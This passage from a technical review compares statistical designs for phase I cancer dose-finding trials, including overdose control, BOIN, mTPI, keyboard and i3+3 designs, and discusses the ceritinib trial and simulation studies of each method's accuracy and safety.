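| 0 of 3 DLTs at level 2 | 0.15 | 0.50 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Then 0 of 3 at level 3 | 0.03 | 0.29 | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| Then 0 of 3 more at level 3 | 0.01 | 0.16 | Level 4 | Level 4 |

After the second cohort, a team using overdose control stays at level 3 because the chance of an overdose, 0.29, is above the bound. Another three patients without a DLT would lower that chance to 0.16, and the team would then move up after one extra cohort at level 3. With a bound of 0.30, the team would have moved up immediately.

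The two methods differ more after a bad result. In the earlier version of the example, two of three patients had DLTs at level 4. The trial returned to level 4 after one good cohort at level 3, when the chance that level 4 was too toxic was 0.47.

A team using the bound would also have started the first cohort lower, at level 1, because before the trial there was a one in three chance that level 2 was too toxic.

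### Bayesian logistic regression and the ceritinib trial

Drug companies have used a related method called Bayesian logistic regression. It keeps the two-parameter curve, with a prior on its height and steepness, but applies the overdose limit to the DLT rate at each dose. If toxicity rises with dose, this is equivalent to limiting the chance that the dose exceeds the MTD, because a dose is above the MTD exactly when its DLT rate is above the target. In practice, the overdose threshold is often the top of a range of acceptable rates instead of a single target.

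Novartis used the method in a phase I trial of ceritinib, a lung cancer drug, in Japanese patients. Burnett and colleagues summarise the rule as giving the next patients the largest dose with less than a 25 percent chance of a DLT rate above 33 percent. Under the full rule, the investigators generally chose, among the doses that passed this test, the one most likely to have a DLT rate between 16 and 33 percent. The model's doses were only recommendations, and doctors also considered blood levels of the drug and other side effects.

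In the escalation part of the trial, three patients received 300 mg a day, six received 450 mg, four received 600 mg and six received 750 mg. One patient at 600 mg and one at 750 mg had a DLT. Under the model, there was a 7.3 percent chance that the DLT rate at 750 mg was above 33 percent, and the investigators named 750 mg as the MTD.

Much of that confidence came from the results at lower doses and the prior. If the investigators had counted only the six patients at 750 mg and treated every DLT rate as equally likely beforehand, the chance would have been about 27 percent, just over the limit, instead of 7.3 percent.

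The 750 mg dose proved hard to tolerate over time. According to *Ceritinib for ALK-Rearrangement–Positive Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer*, doctors had to reduce it in 60 percent of patients, and the median time to the first reduction was seven weeks. An overdose limit controls only the toxicity that investigators count, and the Japanese trial had counted DLTs only in the first cycle, which lasted about three weeks. A later trial found that 450 mg with food worked about as well as 750 mg on an empty stomach and caused less stomach and bowel trouble. *Targeting ALK Rearrangements in NSCLC* reports that the US regulator then approved the lower dose.

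*Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* proposes an extension of the method that also responds to milder toxicity. In this version, the dose rises by less after a patient has a moderate side effect than after only a mild one.

### Raising the bound during the trial

With a fixed bound of 0.25, patients receive doses below the team's best guess at the MTD until the trial ends. Many teams therefore start with a low bound and, as the distribution for the MTD narrows, raise it towards 0.5, where each patient receives the median. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a trial of the drug R115777 in which the bound rose from 0.3 to 0.5. After 33 patients the next dose was 328 mg per square metre, but the 95 percent interval for the MTD still ran from about 160 to 536.

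A rising bound can raise the dose straight after a DLT. A fixed bound prevents this, because a DLT shifts the whole distribution towards lower doses and any fixed percentile falls with it. If the team moves to a higher percentile at the same time, the increase can outweigh that shift. In Wheeler's simulated trial, patient 24 had a DLT at 260 mg, and with the bound still at 0.25 the next patient received 252 mg. If the team had raised the bound to 0.30 after that DLT, the next patient would have received more than 260 mg.

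Actual trials have raised the bound by 0.05 at a time. In Wheeler's simulations with a weak prior and a continuous range of doses, the bound had to rise by 0.07 on average to cause such an escalation at the end of the trial. With a strong prior, a rise of 0.05 was enough by the tenth patient.

The simplest remedy is to raise the bound only after a patient without a DLT. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, tie the bound to the number of patients so far who have had no DLT, leaving out the first:

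bound = α₀ + (0.5 − α₀) × (patients without a DLT) / S, up to a maximum of 0.5.

Here α₀ is the starting bound and S is the number of such patients needed for the bound to reach 0.5. For a trial of 40 patients with a target of one third, setting S to about 12.7 brings the bound to 0.5 halfway through the trial on average.

In 1,000 simulated trials for each of ten dose-toxicity curves, this rule chose the MTD about as well as versions that can escalate after a DLT. Those versions rarely did so. When doses were continuous and the bound rose in steps of 0.05, at most 0.42 percent of the increases in the bound led to an escalation after a DLT. Such escalations were rarer still with six fixed doses, but each one raised the dose by 50 mg.

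In the same simulations, when the trial had six fixed doses, a fixed bound of 0.25 caused the fewest DLTs, but on eight of the ten curves it also treated the smallest share of patients at the MTD. On the other two curves the lowest dose was the MTD, so caution was the right policy. A fixed bound also makes it hard to name an MTD at the end of the trial. The dose the next patient would have received tends to be too low, while the median of the distribution tends to be too high and may be well above any dose that a patient has received.

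### Looking ahead to later patients

Both the continual reassessment method and escalation with overdose control choose each dose as if the next patient were the last. But each result also helps doctors choose doses for later patients, and some doses give more information than others. Bartroff and Lai (2010), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications*, choose doses to minimise the sum of the total loss over all patients and the error in the final estimate of the MTD.

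An exact solution would require working backwards through every possible course of the trial, which is impractical, so Bartroff and Lai use an approximation called rollout. For each dose they might give now, a computer simulates the rest of the trial many times, with later patients dosed by ordinary overdose control. It then picks the dose with the lowest average total loss. Simulating one 24-patient trial this way took 49 minutes on a desktop computer of the time, compared with 0.12 seconds for ordinary overdose control.

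They also propose a faster hybrid design that mixes two doses:

dose = (1 − ε) × (dose from overdose control) + ε × (dose that reveals most about the steepness of the curve).

The weight ε depends on how uncertain the MTD still is. The table shows results from 2,000 simulated trials per design, each with 24 patients and the settings of the 5-fluorouracil trial.

| Design | Total loss | Patients given more than the MTD | Patients with a DLT |
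|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 with ten doses | 1.87 | 1% | 17% |
| Continual reassessment | 1.65 | 63% | 36% |
| Overdose control, bound 0.25 | 1.13 | 20% | 26% |
| Hybrid | 0.92 | 23% | 25% |
| Rollout | 0.81 | 29% | 28% |

Rollout cuts the total loss by about 30 percent compared with ordinary overdose control, although more patients receive doses above the MTD. Bartroff and Lai infer that its overdoses are smaller. Some patients face a slightly higher risk so that later ones receive better doses, which an ethics committee might question. The comparison favours designs built on overdose control, because Bartroff and Lai scored every design with overdose control's asymmetric loss. In these simulations, the continual reassessment method gave slightly more accurate final estimates of the MTD than the other designs.

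### When the distribution is wrong

In those simulations, the true MTDs came from the same distribution that the designs assumed. Bartroff and Lai also ran simulations with the true MTD fixed at about 183 mg, near the bottom of the assumed range of 140 to 425 mg. Under ordinary overdose control, the share of patients given more than the MTD rose from 20 to 46 percent, although the bound was still 0.25. This happened because doses rose too high early in the trial, with the second patient already receiving 211 mg. Under rollout, starting with six patients on a cautious variant of 3+3 reduced the share from 39 to 33 percent.

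The distribution can also be wrong because patients differ. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a trial of the drug ABR-217620 with a target toxicity rate of 20 percent. The model adjusted each dose for the patient's level of an antibody against the drug, but not for the type of cancer. Overall, 6 of 39 patients (15 percent) had a DLT, which is below the target. But the rate was 36 percent among the 11 patients with kidney cancer and about 7 percent among the 28 with lung or pancreatic cancer, who received doses that were too low.

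### Penalising toxic doses directly

The loss behind the feasibility bound is measured in units of dose, so a dose 50 mg above the MTD has the same loss however much it raises the patient's risk of toxicity. Among the ten curves that Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander simulated, going 50 mg above the MTD raises the DLT rate from 33 to 84 percent on one curve and to 46 percent on another.

Mozgunov and Jaki build the asymmetry into the DLT rate instead. They keep the one-parameter curve of the continual reassessment method but replace the squared distance from the target with

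(p − θ)² / (pᶜ × (1 − p)²⁻ᶜ),

where p is the DLT rate at a dose and c is a number between 0 and 2. The team averages this over the possible curves and chooses the dose with the lowest value. The penalty becomes infinite as p approaches 0 or 1, which discourages both useless and very toxic doses. Setting c to twice the target gives nearly the same choices as the original method, and smaller values are more cautious. For example, if the target is 30 percent and two doses have estimated rates of 20 and 40 percent, both are equally far from the target. With c = 0.5 the penalties are 0.031 and 0.034, so the next patient receives the lower dose.

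In the worked example, after the two good cohorts, c = 0.3 still moves the trial up to level 4, while c = 0.1 keeps it at level 3.

Mozgunov and Jaki simulated a breast cancer trial of the drug everolimus by drawing patients' outcomes at random from its real results. The trial had three dosing schedules and a target of 30 percent. Under the original criterion, doctors would have stopped the trial for toxicity after treating 21 patients, 10 of whom had DLTs. With c = 0.3, they would have stopped it after nine patients and four DLTs. The simulation used a single random ordering of the outcomes, and Mozgunov and Jaki chose the first cohort's results themselves.

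Their simulations are stronger evidence because they used the ten curves from Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander rather than curves designed for the paper. With c = 0.1, the new criterion led to about as many DLTs as overdose control with a fixed bound of 0.25, but it picked the correct dose in 68 percent of trials, 16 percentage points more often than the fixed bound did. Compared with c = 0.65, which behaves almost like the original method, c = 0.1 led to about two fewer DLTs per 40 patients but picked the correct dose 4 percentage points less often.

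## Interval designs and decision tables: BOIN and its relatives

The continual reassessment method and escalation with overdose control both need a computer to refit a curve after every cohort. Interval designs instead use a lower and an upper boundary around the target toxicity rate, which statisticians set before the trial. During the trial, doctors calculate the share of all patients treated so far at the current dose who have had a DLT. If the share is at or below the lower boundary, the next cohort moves up one level. If it is at or above the upper boundary, the next cohort moves down one level. If it is between the boundaries, the dose stays the same. Because only a few dozen results are possible, the rule fits into a small printed table.

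Yuan and Chappell suggested the idea in 2004, and Ivanova, Flournoy and Chung formalized it in 2007 as the cumulative cohort design. Choosing the boundaries is the hard part. If they are too close to the target, the trial moves up and down on chance results, and if they are too far, it stays at a wrong dose.

### How BOIN sets the boundaries

In *Bayesian Decision-optimal Interval Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials* (2013), Liu and Yuan chose the boundaries that minimize the chance of a wrong decision. They named the method the Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN, in the published version, *Bayesian optimal interval designs for phase I clinical trials* (2015).

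They start with three possible DLT rates for the current dose:

- θ, the target, where the right decision is to stay.
- θ₁, the highest rate that investigators would still call too low, where the right decision is to move up.
- θ₂, the lowest rate that they would call too toxic, where the right decision is to move down.

By default, θ₁ is 0.6 times the target and θ₂ is 1.4 times. Liu and Yuan advise against values much closer to the target, because a phase I trial has too few patients to distinguish such rates from the target.

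If the three rates are equally likely beforehand, the chance of a wrong decision is

⅓ × P(not staying | θ) + ⅓ × P(not moving up | θ₁) + ⅓ × P(not moving down | θ₂).

Each possible number of DLTs leads to one decision, and that decision is right for only one of the three rates. The chance of error is therefore lowest when each result leads to the decision that suits the rate under which the result is most probable. With y DLTs in n patients, the trial should move up when

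θ₁^y × (1 − θ₁)^(n − y) ≥ θ^y × (1 − θ)^(n − y).

Taking logarithms and dividing by n leaves a condition on y/n, the observed share. The same steps with θ₂ give the upper boundary:

lower boundary = log[(1 − θ₁) / (1 − θ)] / log[θ(1 − θ₁) / (θ₁(1 − θ))]

upper boundary = log[(1 − θ) / (1 − θ₂)] / log[θ₂(1 − θ) / (θ(1 − θ₂))].

Neither formula contains n or the dose level, so the same two boundaries apply throughout the trial. For a target of 30 percent, θ₁ is 18 percent and θ₂ is 42 percent, which gives boundaries of 0.236 and 0.359. The table shows the probability of some results under each rate.

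| Result | If the rate is 18% | If the rate is 30% | If the rate is 42% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 55% | 34% | 20% | Up |
| 1 of 3 | 36% | 44% | 42% | Stay |
| 2 of 3 | 8% | 19% | 31% | Down |
| 1 of 6 | 40% | 30% | 17% | Up |
| 2 of 6 | 22% | 32% | 30% | Stay |
| 3 of 6 | 6% | 19% | 29% | Down |

Some of these decisions are close. Two DLTs in six patients are almost as probable when the true DLT rate is 42 percent as when it is 30 percent. Even with the best possible boundaries, if the three rates are equally likely, the decision is wrong 54 percent of the time after three patients and 49 percent of the time after six, compared with 67 percent for a decision picked at random.

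Gao, Fernandes and Klein, in *Statistical Review and Evaluation*, a review for the US Food and Drug Administration, found that the 2015 derivation did not hold in general. The correction is to move down only when the observed share is above the upper boundary, not when it equals it. This hardly matters in practice because a share such as 2/6 or 5/14 almost never equals the boundary. They also point out that the derivation minimises errors one decision at a time and treats the number of patients at the dose as fixed, although it depends on earlier decisions.

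### Running a trial from the table

BOIN also has a rule for dropping a dose permanently. After at least three patients have received a dose, statisticians calculate the probability that its DLT rate is above the target, treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely beforehand. If this probability exceeds 95 percent, the investigators drop that dose and all higher ones. If they drop the lowest dose, the trial ends. The following table combines this rule with the boundaries for a target of 30 percent.

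| Patients at the dose | DLTs: move up | DLTs: stay | DLTs: move down | DLTs: move down and drop the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0–1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
| 9 | 0–2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
| 12 | 0–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 or more |
| 15 | 0–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8 or more |
| 18 | 0–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9 or more |

After the first three patients at a dose, BOIN's decisions to move up or stay match the 3+3 rule. After two DLTs, a 3+3 trial permanently stops escalating, while a BOIN trial can return to that dose later.

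Yuan, Hess and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian Optimal Interval Design*, show the difference in a hypothetical trial with five doses, 30 patients and a target of 30 percent. The investigators treat one patient at a time until the first DLT, which happens in the third patient, at level 3. They then switch to cohorts of three. After one DLT in five patients at level 3 (a sixth could not be evaluated), the trial moves up to level 4, where two of three patients have DLTs. It goes back to level 3, where the next three patients have none, bringing the total there to one DLT in eight. The trial then returns to level 4 and stays there. By the end, 5 of 17 patients at level 4 (29 percent) have had a DLT, and level 4 is the MTD. A 3+3 trial would have stopped after the two DLTs at level 4 and chosen level 3 as the MTD.

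Interval designs also work when level 3 has five patients instead of six. The 3+3 rule has no instruction for five, but doctors can compare a toxicity rate of 1/5 with the boundaries as easily as 1/6.

The table depends heavily on the target. For a target of 25 percent, the boundaries are 0.197 and 0.298. After three patients at a dose, the trial moves up if there are no DLTs and down if there is one (33 percent). It cannot stay after six patients either, because 1/6 is below the lower boundary and 2/6 is above the upper one. A trial can stay at a dose only once nine patients have received it. For the invented drug from the start of the report, whose MTD has a true DLT rate of exactly 25 percent, the trial moves up after the first cohort at the MTD 42 percent of the time and down 58 percent of the time.

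Liu and Yuan proved that a very long trial will settle at a dose whose true DLT rate lies between the boundaries. If several doses qualify, the trial may settle at any of them, and if none does, it keeps moving between the two doses whose rates fall on either side of the boundaries. They also proved that a trial never moves up while the observed DLT rate at the current dose is above the target. This is weaker than the coherence rule for cohorts, which forbids moving up when the DLT rate in the latest cohort alone is above the target. Suppose one of six patients at level 3 has had a DLT, the trial moves up to level 4 and back, and one of the next three patients at level 3 has a DLT. The total at level 3 is then 2 of 9, or 22 percent, so the trial moves up, although a third of the latest cohort had a DLT and the target is 30 percent.

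### Choosing the MTD at the end

The observed rates at the end of a trial may not rise with dose. Suppose 30 patients have produced these results, all of them consistent with the table for a 30 percent target:

| Dose level | DLTs / patients | Estimated rate | Smoothed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 3 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 1 / 6 | 17% | 13% |
| 3 | 1 / 9 | 12% | 13% |
| 4 | 4 / 12 | 33% | 33% |

The estimates in the third column include a tiny adjustment that keeps a dose with no DLTs from having a rate of exactly zero. Level 3 looks safer than level 2, which contradicts the assumption that toxicity rises with dose. Statisticians correct this with isotonic regression, which replaces neighbouring estimates that are in the wrong order with their weighted average, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. The MTD is the dose whose smoothed rate is closest to the target, here level 4.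 If two doses tie below the target, statisticians choose the higher one, and if they tie above it, the lower one.

### The modified toxicity probability interval design

Ji, Liu and Bekele published another table-based design in 2010, the modified toxicity probability interval design, or mTPI. It uses a range of acceptable DLT rates, such as 25 to 35 percent for a target of 30 percent. Yang, Wang and Ji (2015) describe the steps in *An Integrated Dose-Finding Tool for Phase I Trials in Oncology*. Statisticians start by treating every DLT rate as equally likely, then update these probabilities with the results at the current dose. They calculate the probability that the true rate is below, inside or above the range, and divide each probability by the length of its interval. The trial moves up a dose if the result is largest for the interval below the range, stays if it is largest for the range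 itself, and moves down if it is largest for the interval above.

Dividing by length causes trouble when the results are bad. After three DLTs in six patients, the calculation for a target of 30 percent is:

| True DLT rate | Probability | Length of interval | Probability ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 7% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 25 to 35% | 13% | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| Above 35% | 80% | 0.65 | 1.23 |

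The trial stays at the dose and gives it to more patients, despite an 80 percent chance that it is too toxic. Liu, Wang and Ji (2019) report in *The i3+3 Design for Phase I Clinical Trials* that hospital ethics boards and regulators objected to this decision. Yang and colleagues' software lets users change that table entry by hand and simulate the effect.

In 2017, two teams published essentially the same fix, one as mTPI-2 and the other as the keyboard design. Both divide the possible DLT rates into intervals of equal width, called keys, one of which is the acceptable range. The trial raises the dose if the most probable key is below the acceptable range, lowers it if that key is above, and otherwise keeps it the same. After three DLTs in six patients, the most probable key is 45 to 55 percent, so the trial lowers the dose. That key has a probability of 22 percent, compared with 13 percent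 for the acceptable range of 25 to 35 percent.

### The i3+3 rule

Liu and colleagues wanted decisions like these from a rule that doctors could remember. Their i3+3 design (the "i" stands for interval) also starts from a range of acceptable rates:

1. If the observed DLT rate is below the range, move up.
2. If it is inside the range, stay.
3. If it is above the range, recalculate the rate with one DLT fewer. If the new rate is below the range, stay. Otherwise, move down.

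The third step accounts for how much one patient can change the DLT rate in a small group. After three DLTs in six patients, one fewer would give 33 percent, which is inside the range of 25 to 35 percent, so the trial moves down a dose. With a target of 17 percent and a range of 12 to 22 percent, one DLT in three patients is above the range, but one fewer would give zero, which is below it, so the trial stays at the same dose. In that case the 3+3 rule also treats three more patients at the same dose, while mTPI-2 moves down.

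The rule allows for the possibility that a single DLT in three patients is bad luck, but it still moves the trial up to the next dose after no DLTs in three patients, even though that may equally be good luck.

### One decision problem behind several designs

*A Unified Decision Framework for Phase I Dose-Finding Designs* (Duan, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) shows that BOIN, the cumulative cohort design, mTPI and the keyboard design solve the same problem. Each design divides the possible DLT rates into groups and treats the groups as equally likely before the trial. After each cohort, it updates these probabilities and takes the action assigned to the most probable group. This is the best choice if every wrong decision carries the same loss and right decisions carry none. The designs differ mainly in how they describe the possible rates within each group.

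The last two columns of the table give the designs' decisions for two results. The BOIN decisions use its default settings, and the others use a range of five percentage points on either side of the target.

| Design | Rates considered possible | 3 of 6 DLTs, target 30% | 1 of 3 DLTs, target 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOIN | Three single rates | Down | Down |
| Cumulative cohort | Three single rates, chosen so that the boundaries match the range | Down | Down |
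| mTPI | Three intervals of unequal length | Stay | Stay |
| Keyboard (mTPI-2) | Many intervals of equal length | Down | Down |
| i3+3 | None, because it is a rule without a model | Down | Stay |

The framework also explains mTPI's problem. The design gives three intervals of unequal length the same starting probability. In the shortest interval that probability is spread over less width, so a rate of 30 percent starts with a much higher weight than a rate of 60 percent. Duan and colleagues connect this to Ockham's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data, because the shortest interval acts as the simplest explanation.

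Duan and colleagues applied the same principle to the continual reassessment method, giving each dose its own group of curves under which that dose is the MTD. In their simulations, the average results for all the designs, including i3+3, were within about two percentage points of each other.

These designs treat all errors as equally bad, whereas escalation with overdose control treats an overdose as worse than an underdose. After two DLTs in six patients, BOIN's three rates have probabilities of 26, 38 and 36 percent, and the trial stays at the dose despite the 36 percent chance that it is too toxic. With a feasibility bound of 0.25, the same probabilities would send the next patients to a lower dose. Duan and colleagues note that investigators could treat a wrong escalation as a worse error, but that the resulting rules are usually more complex and harder to interpret.

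### What is lost by looking at one dose at a time

Like the 3+3 rule, interval designs base the next dose only on results at the current one. They also give no estimate of the risk at untried doses, so the trial has to pass through every level.

Even results at the next dose have little effect on the decision to move there. In the hypothetical trial by Yuan and colleagues, two of the three patients treated at level 4 had already had DLTs when the table sent the trial back to that level because of good results at level 3. If every DLT rate was equally likely beforehand, two DLTs in three patients make it 92 percent probable that the rate at level 4 is above the target, just short of the 95 percent needed to drop the dose. The continual reassessment method made the same move in the earlier worked example, but its estimate for level 4 also counted the DLTs there.

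Duan and colleagues acknowledge that treating the doses as unrelated is unrealistic, but argue that it does little harm because the trial moves only one level at a time. Yang and colleagues add that a model linking the doses may not help by itself when each dose has only a few patients. Liu and Yuan tried giving higher doses a higher starting probability of being too toxic, but this did not improve the design. They think the rule of moving one level up or down already contains the assumption that toxicity rises with dose.

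Gao and colleagues warn that BOIN may perform poorly when this assumption is false, as with some drug combinations, or when toxicity appears late. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* (Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes versions for both cases.

Ignoring the other doses can be a problem at the end of the trial, because isotonic regression changes estimates only when they are in the wrong order. If one of three patients at the top dose has a DLT, the estimate there stays at 33 percent, however safe the doses just below it were. When isotonic regression does average estimates, the weights come from the same few patients, so they are unreliable too.

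*Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* (Wakayama, Momozaki and Ando, 2025) keeps the BOIN table during the trial and replaces only this last step. After the final patient, the method fits a two-parameter dose-toxicity curve to all the results and selects the dose whose fitted DLT rate is closest to the target. The curve uses the actual doses, so it reflects that 50 mg is closer to 33 mg than to 100 mg. In the paper's simulations, this improved selection accuracy by about 6 percent on average, and by more than 10 percent in some cases.

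As in the continual reassessment method, a very wide prior favours extreme curves. Wakayama and colleagues therefore set a plausible range of DLT rates for each dose and choose the prior that fits those ranges best. A badly chosen curve can still lead to the wrong MTD, which would affect patients in phase II, but it cannot affect doses in the trial itself because the investigators fit it only after the last patient.

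## How the designs compare in simulations and in reanalysed trials

A real trial cannot show which design is best, because it runs only once and nobody learns the true DLT rate at each dose. Statisticians therefore test designs by simulating trials of invented drugs. They set a true DLT rate for every dose, but the design doesn't use these rates to choose doses. For each simulated patient, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the patient has a DLT if the number is below the true rate at their dose. At a dose with a rate of 25 percent, any draw below 0.25 means a DLT. The design chooses the next dose from these results, as it would in a real trial.

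Statisticians estimate a design's operating characteristics from 1,000 or more such trials, so the estimates contain some chance error. If a design finds the MTD in 60 percent of 1,000 simulated trials, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a two-point gap between designs is weak evidence that one is better.

### The continual reassessment method against 3+3

Iasonos, Wilton and colleagues (2008), in *A comprehensive comparison of the continual reassessment method to the standard 3+3*, simulated 1,000 trials in each of eight scenarios, three with five doses and five with eight doses. The target toxicity rate was 25 percent. They ran several versions of the continual reassessment method, most of them with exactly 20 patients treated one at a time. The table gives the results for the version that starts at the lowest dose and never skips a level.

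| Scenario | Number of doses | MTD and its true DLT rate | MTD found, continual reassessment | MTD found, 3+3 | Median DLTs, continual reassessment | Median DLTs, 3+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5th, 22% | 63% | 39% | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5th, 25% | 69% | 33% | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5th, 28% | 59% | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 8th, 25% | 66% | 32% | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 8th, 24% | 57% | 23% | 3 | 3 |
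| 6 | 8 | 7th, 24% | 17% | 19% | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | 2nd, 22% | 50% | 41% | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 4th, 25% | 42% | 26% | 5 | 3 |

In all scenarios except scenario 6, the three versions with 20 patients found the MTD in 41 to 69 percent of trials, compared with 23 to 41 percent for 3+3. They also treated more patients at the MTD. In scenario 2, the version shown treated half of its patients at that dose, compared with 16 percent under 3+3.

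Every design did badly in scenario 6, where the seventh dose had a DLT rate of 24 percent and the eighth 28 percent. The model-based versions mostly chose the eighth, which counts as an error, although few oncologists would worry about a difference of 4 percentage points.

Scenario 7 is the important exception. The MTD was the second of eight doses, but the skeleton put it at the fourth, where half of patients have a DLT. The continual reassessment method caused a median of six DLTs, against three for 3+3, and found the MTD only slightly more often. Part of the difference comes from trial size. The 3+3 trials stopped after about 12 patients, compared with 20 for the continual reassessment method, so the DLT rates were about 25 and 30 percent. The continual reassessment method had the same median number of DLTs whether it started at the lowest dose or the fourth.

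The scenarios favour fast designs. In five of the eight, the MTD was the highest dose, so no patient could receive a dose above it. In scenario 6, the only dose above the MTD was barely more toxic than the MTD itself. Only scenarios 7 and 8 meaningfully test overshoot, and in both, the model-based versions caused more DLTs than 3+3.

The method also reduces patient numbers less than its reputation suggests. With five doses, the 20-patient versions settled on the MTD after a median of 14 to 17 patients, and 3+3 reached it after 16. With eight doses and the MTD near the top, the model-based versions needed 15 to 18 patients and 3+3 needed 25. When two or three patients joined each month, treating one patient at a time took about five months longer than treating cohorts. Most of that delay disappeared when Iasonos and colleagues let a new patient start while one earlier patient was still under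 observation.

Finding the right dose is easier than estimating its toxicity precisely. In a second set of simulations, trials continued until the 90 percent interval for the DLT rate at the MTD lay between 10 and 35 percent, or until they had treated six patients per dose level. With five doses and at most 30 patients, only 22 to 34 percent of trials narrowed the interval to that range.

### Seven designs on three curves

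A later comparison by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues covers more of the designs. They set the target DLT rate at 20 percent and made the third dose the MTD on three different dose-toxicity curves. The doses just below and just above the MTD have DLT rates of 4 and 71 percent on the steep curve, 6 and 42 percent on the middle curve, and 9 and 34 percent on the shallow curve. Each cell in the table gives results for the steep, middle and shallow curves, in that order.

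| Design | Trials that found the MTD (%) | Patients treated below the MTD (%) | Patients treated above the MTD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 68 / 49 / 37 | 50 / 49 / 50 | 18 / 23 / 24 |
| Simple accelerated titration | 63 / 36 / 27 | 32 / 30 / 30 | 43 / 47 / 49 |
| BOIN | 72 / 59 / 40 | 50 / 50 / 58 | 9 / 13 / 13 |
| mTPI | 76 / 63 / 45 | 42 / 40 / 48 | 10 / 18 / 19 |
| Toxicity equivalence range | 70 / 57 / 45 | 47 / 47 / 50 | 10 / 15 / 18 |
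| Continual reassessment | 76 / 74 / 54 | 44 / 43 / 50 | 9 / 15 / 16 |
| Overdose control | 70 / 57 / 40 | 40 / 23 / 24 | 12 / 30 / 36 |

The toxicity equivalence range design compares the observed DLT rate with a fixed range around the target, much as BOIN does. Simple accelerated titration treats one patient per dose until the first DLT and then switches to 3+3. Unlike the design by Simon and colleagues, it does not use moderate side effects as a warning.

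The shape of the curve matters more than the choice among the newer designs. All seven found the MTD in more than 60 percent of trials on the steep curve, but only the continual reassessment method passed 50 percent on the shallow one. Choosing the wrong dose is also less serious on the shallow curve, where the dose above the MTD has a DLT rate of 34 percent, compared with 71 percent on the steep curve.

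Accelerated titration treated a high percentage of its patients above the MTD, but its trials enrolled very few patients. On the middle curve, it overdosed about four of roughly eight patients (47 percent), compared with about three of 14 (23 percent) in an average 3+3 trial. Overdose control treated about seven of its 24 patients above the MTD.

That result is odd for a design built to prevent overdoses. On the shallow curve, the design also selected a dose above the MTD in half of the trials. The settings may be the reason, because the program that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues used lets investigators raise the feasibility bound during a trial, and a bound near 0.5 allows about an even chance of an overdose for each patient. By contrast, Liu and colleagues tested a Bayesian logistic regression model with the bound at 0.5 throughout and found it safer than the other designs, but so conservative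 that it was among the worst at finding the MTD. Investigators therefore can't judge a design's safety well without knowing its settings.

A review of 41 completed trials, cited by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, provides a rough check on the simulations of 3+3. About 45 percent of patients received less than the MTD and about 20 percent received more, close to the simulated figures. The review covered only trials that reached an MTD, and it had to use each trial's own MTD as the standard.

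### How the set-up can favour a design

In the table above, the newer designs had 21 to 24 patients, and the average 3+3 trial had 13 to 15. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also simulated a rule that treats patients in fives and moves up a dose after at most two DLTs in ten patients. With an average of 26 or 27 patients, it found the MTD in 58 percent of trials on the middle curve and 45 percent on the shallow one, about as often as BOIN and mTPI. Much of the lead that BOIN and mTPI have over 3+3 on these two curves may therefore come from treating more patients. The continual reassessment method was still ahead, and in the eight-dose scenarios of Iasonos and colleagues it beat 3+3 while treating 20 patients, compared with about 27 for 3+3.

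The results also depend on the number of doses, and most comparisons use five or more. In the three-dose trials that Hinsley simulated, 3+3 found the MTD 46 percent of the time on average, and the continual reassessment method found it 36 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the prior and the cohort size.

The same rule can look good or bad depending on the target. On the shallow curve, the second dose is the MTD for a 10 percent target. The 3+3 rule found it in only 27 percent of trials, while a five-patient rule suited to that target found it in 43 percent. For a 33 percent target, 3+3 and similar rules found the MTD in 20 to 31 percent of trials, and rules meant for higher rates found it in about 40 percent.

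Frankel, Garrett-Mayer and Krailo (2022), in *Explicit underdose control based on toxicity*, point out that 3+3 explores rising doses within limits on risk to patients and does not target any DLT rate. On that view, simulations that score 3+3 against a target rate judge it by a goal it was not designed to meet. This is a fair account of the rule, but investigators take the dose it selects into phase II, where that choice affects patients whatever the rule was designed to do.

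The results also depend on which doses are scored as correct. Liu and colleagues count any dose within 5 points of the target, and the more recent *Seamless monotherapy-combination phase I dose-escalation model-based design* counts any dose with a DLT risk of 20 to 30 percent. In scenario 6 above, this rule would accept both the 24 percent and the 28 percent dose, and the worst result in the comparison would largely disappear.

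Designs can rank in the opposite order on safety depending on how it is measured. Iasonos and colleagues counted DLTs, and 3+3 had the fewest or tied for the fewest in nearly every scenario. Liu and colleagues measured the share of patients treated at or below the MTD in 42 scenarios, and 3+3 came last. A 3+3 trial usually stops soon after it reaches a dose that is too toxic, so few people have DLTs, but the last cohort, treated above the MTD, is a large share of a small trial. A third of the scenarios in Liu and colleagues' study also had a target DLT rate of 10 percent, well below the rate at which 3+3 tends to stop.

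Some sets of scenarios make all designs look weak. Liao, Zhou and colleagues (2022) used 15 scenarios in *A hybrid design for dose-finding oncology clinical trials*, and in ten of them a neighbouring dose has a toxicity rate within 5 percentage points of the MTD's. When a 3+3 trial stopped with fewer than 30 patients, they assigned the remaining patients to the dose the rule had already chosen. This raises the number of people treated at that dose, but the extra results cannot correct a wrong choice.

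Starting a trial further below the MTD mainly increases the share of patients who receive too little. When Ananthakrishnan and colleagues added three lower doses, each half of the next, accuracy on the steep curve hardly changed, but the share of patients treated below the MTD rose from 50 to 71 percent under 3+3 and from 44 to 61 percent under the continual reassessment method.

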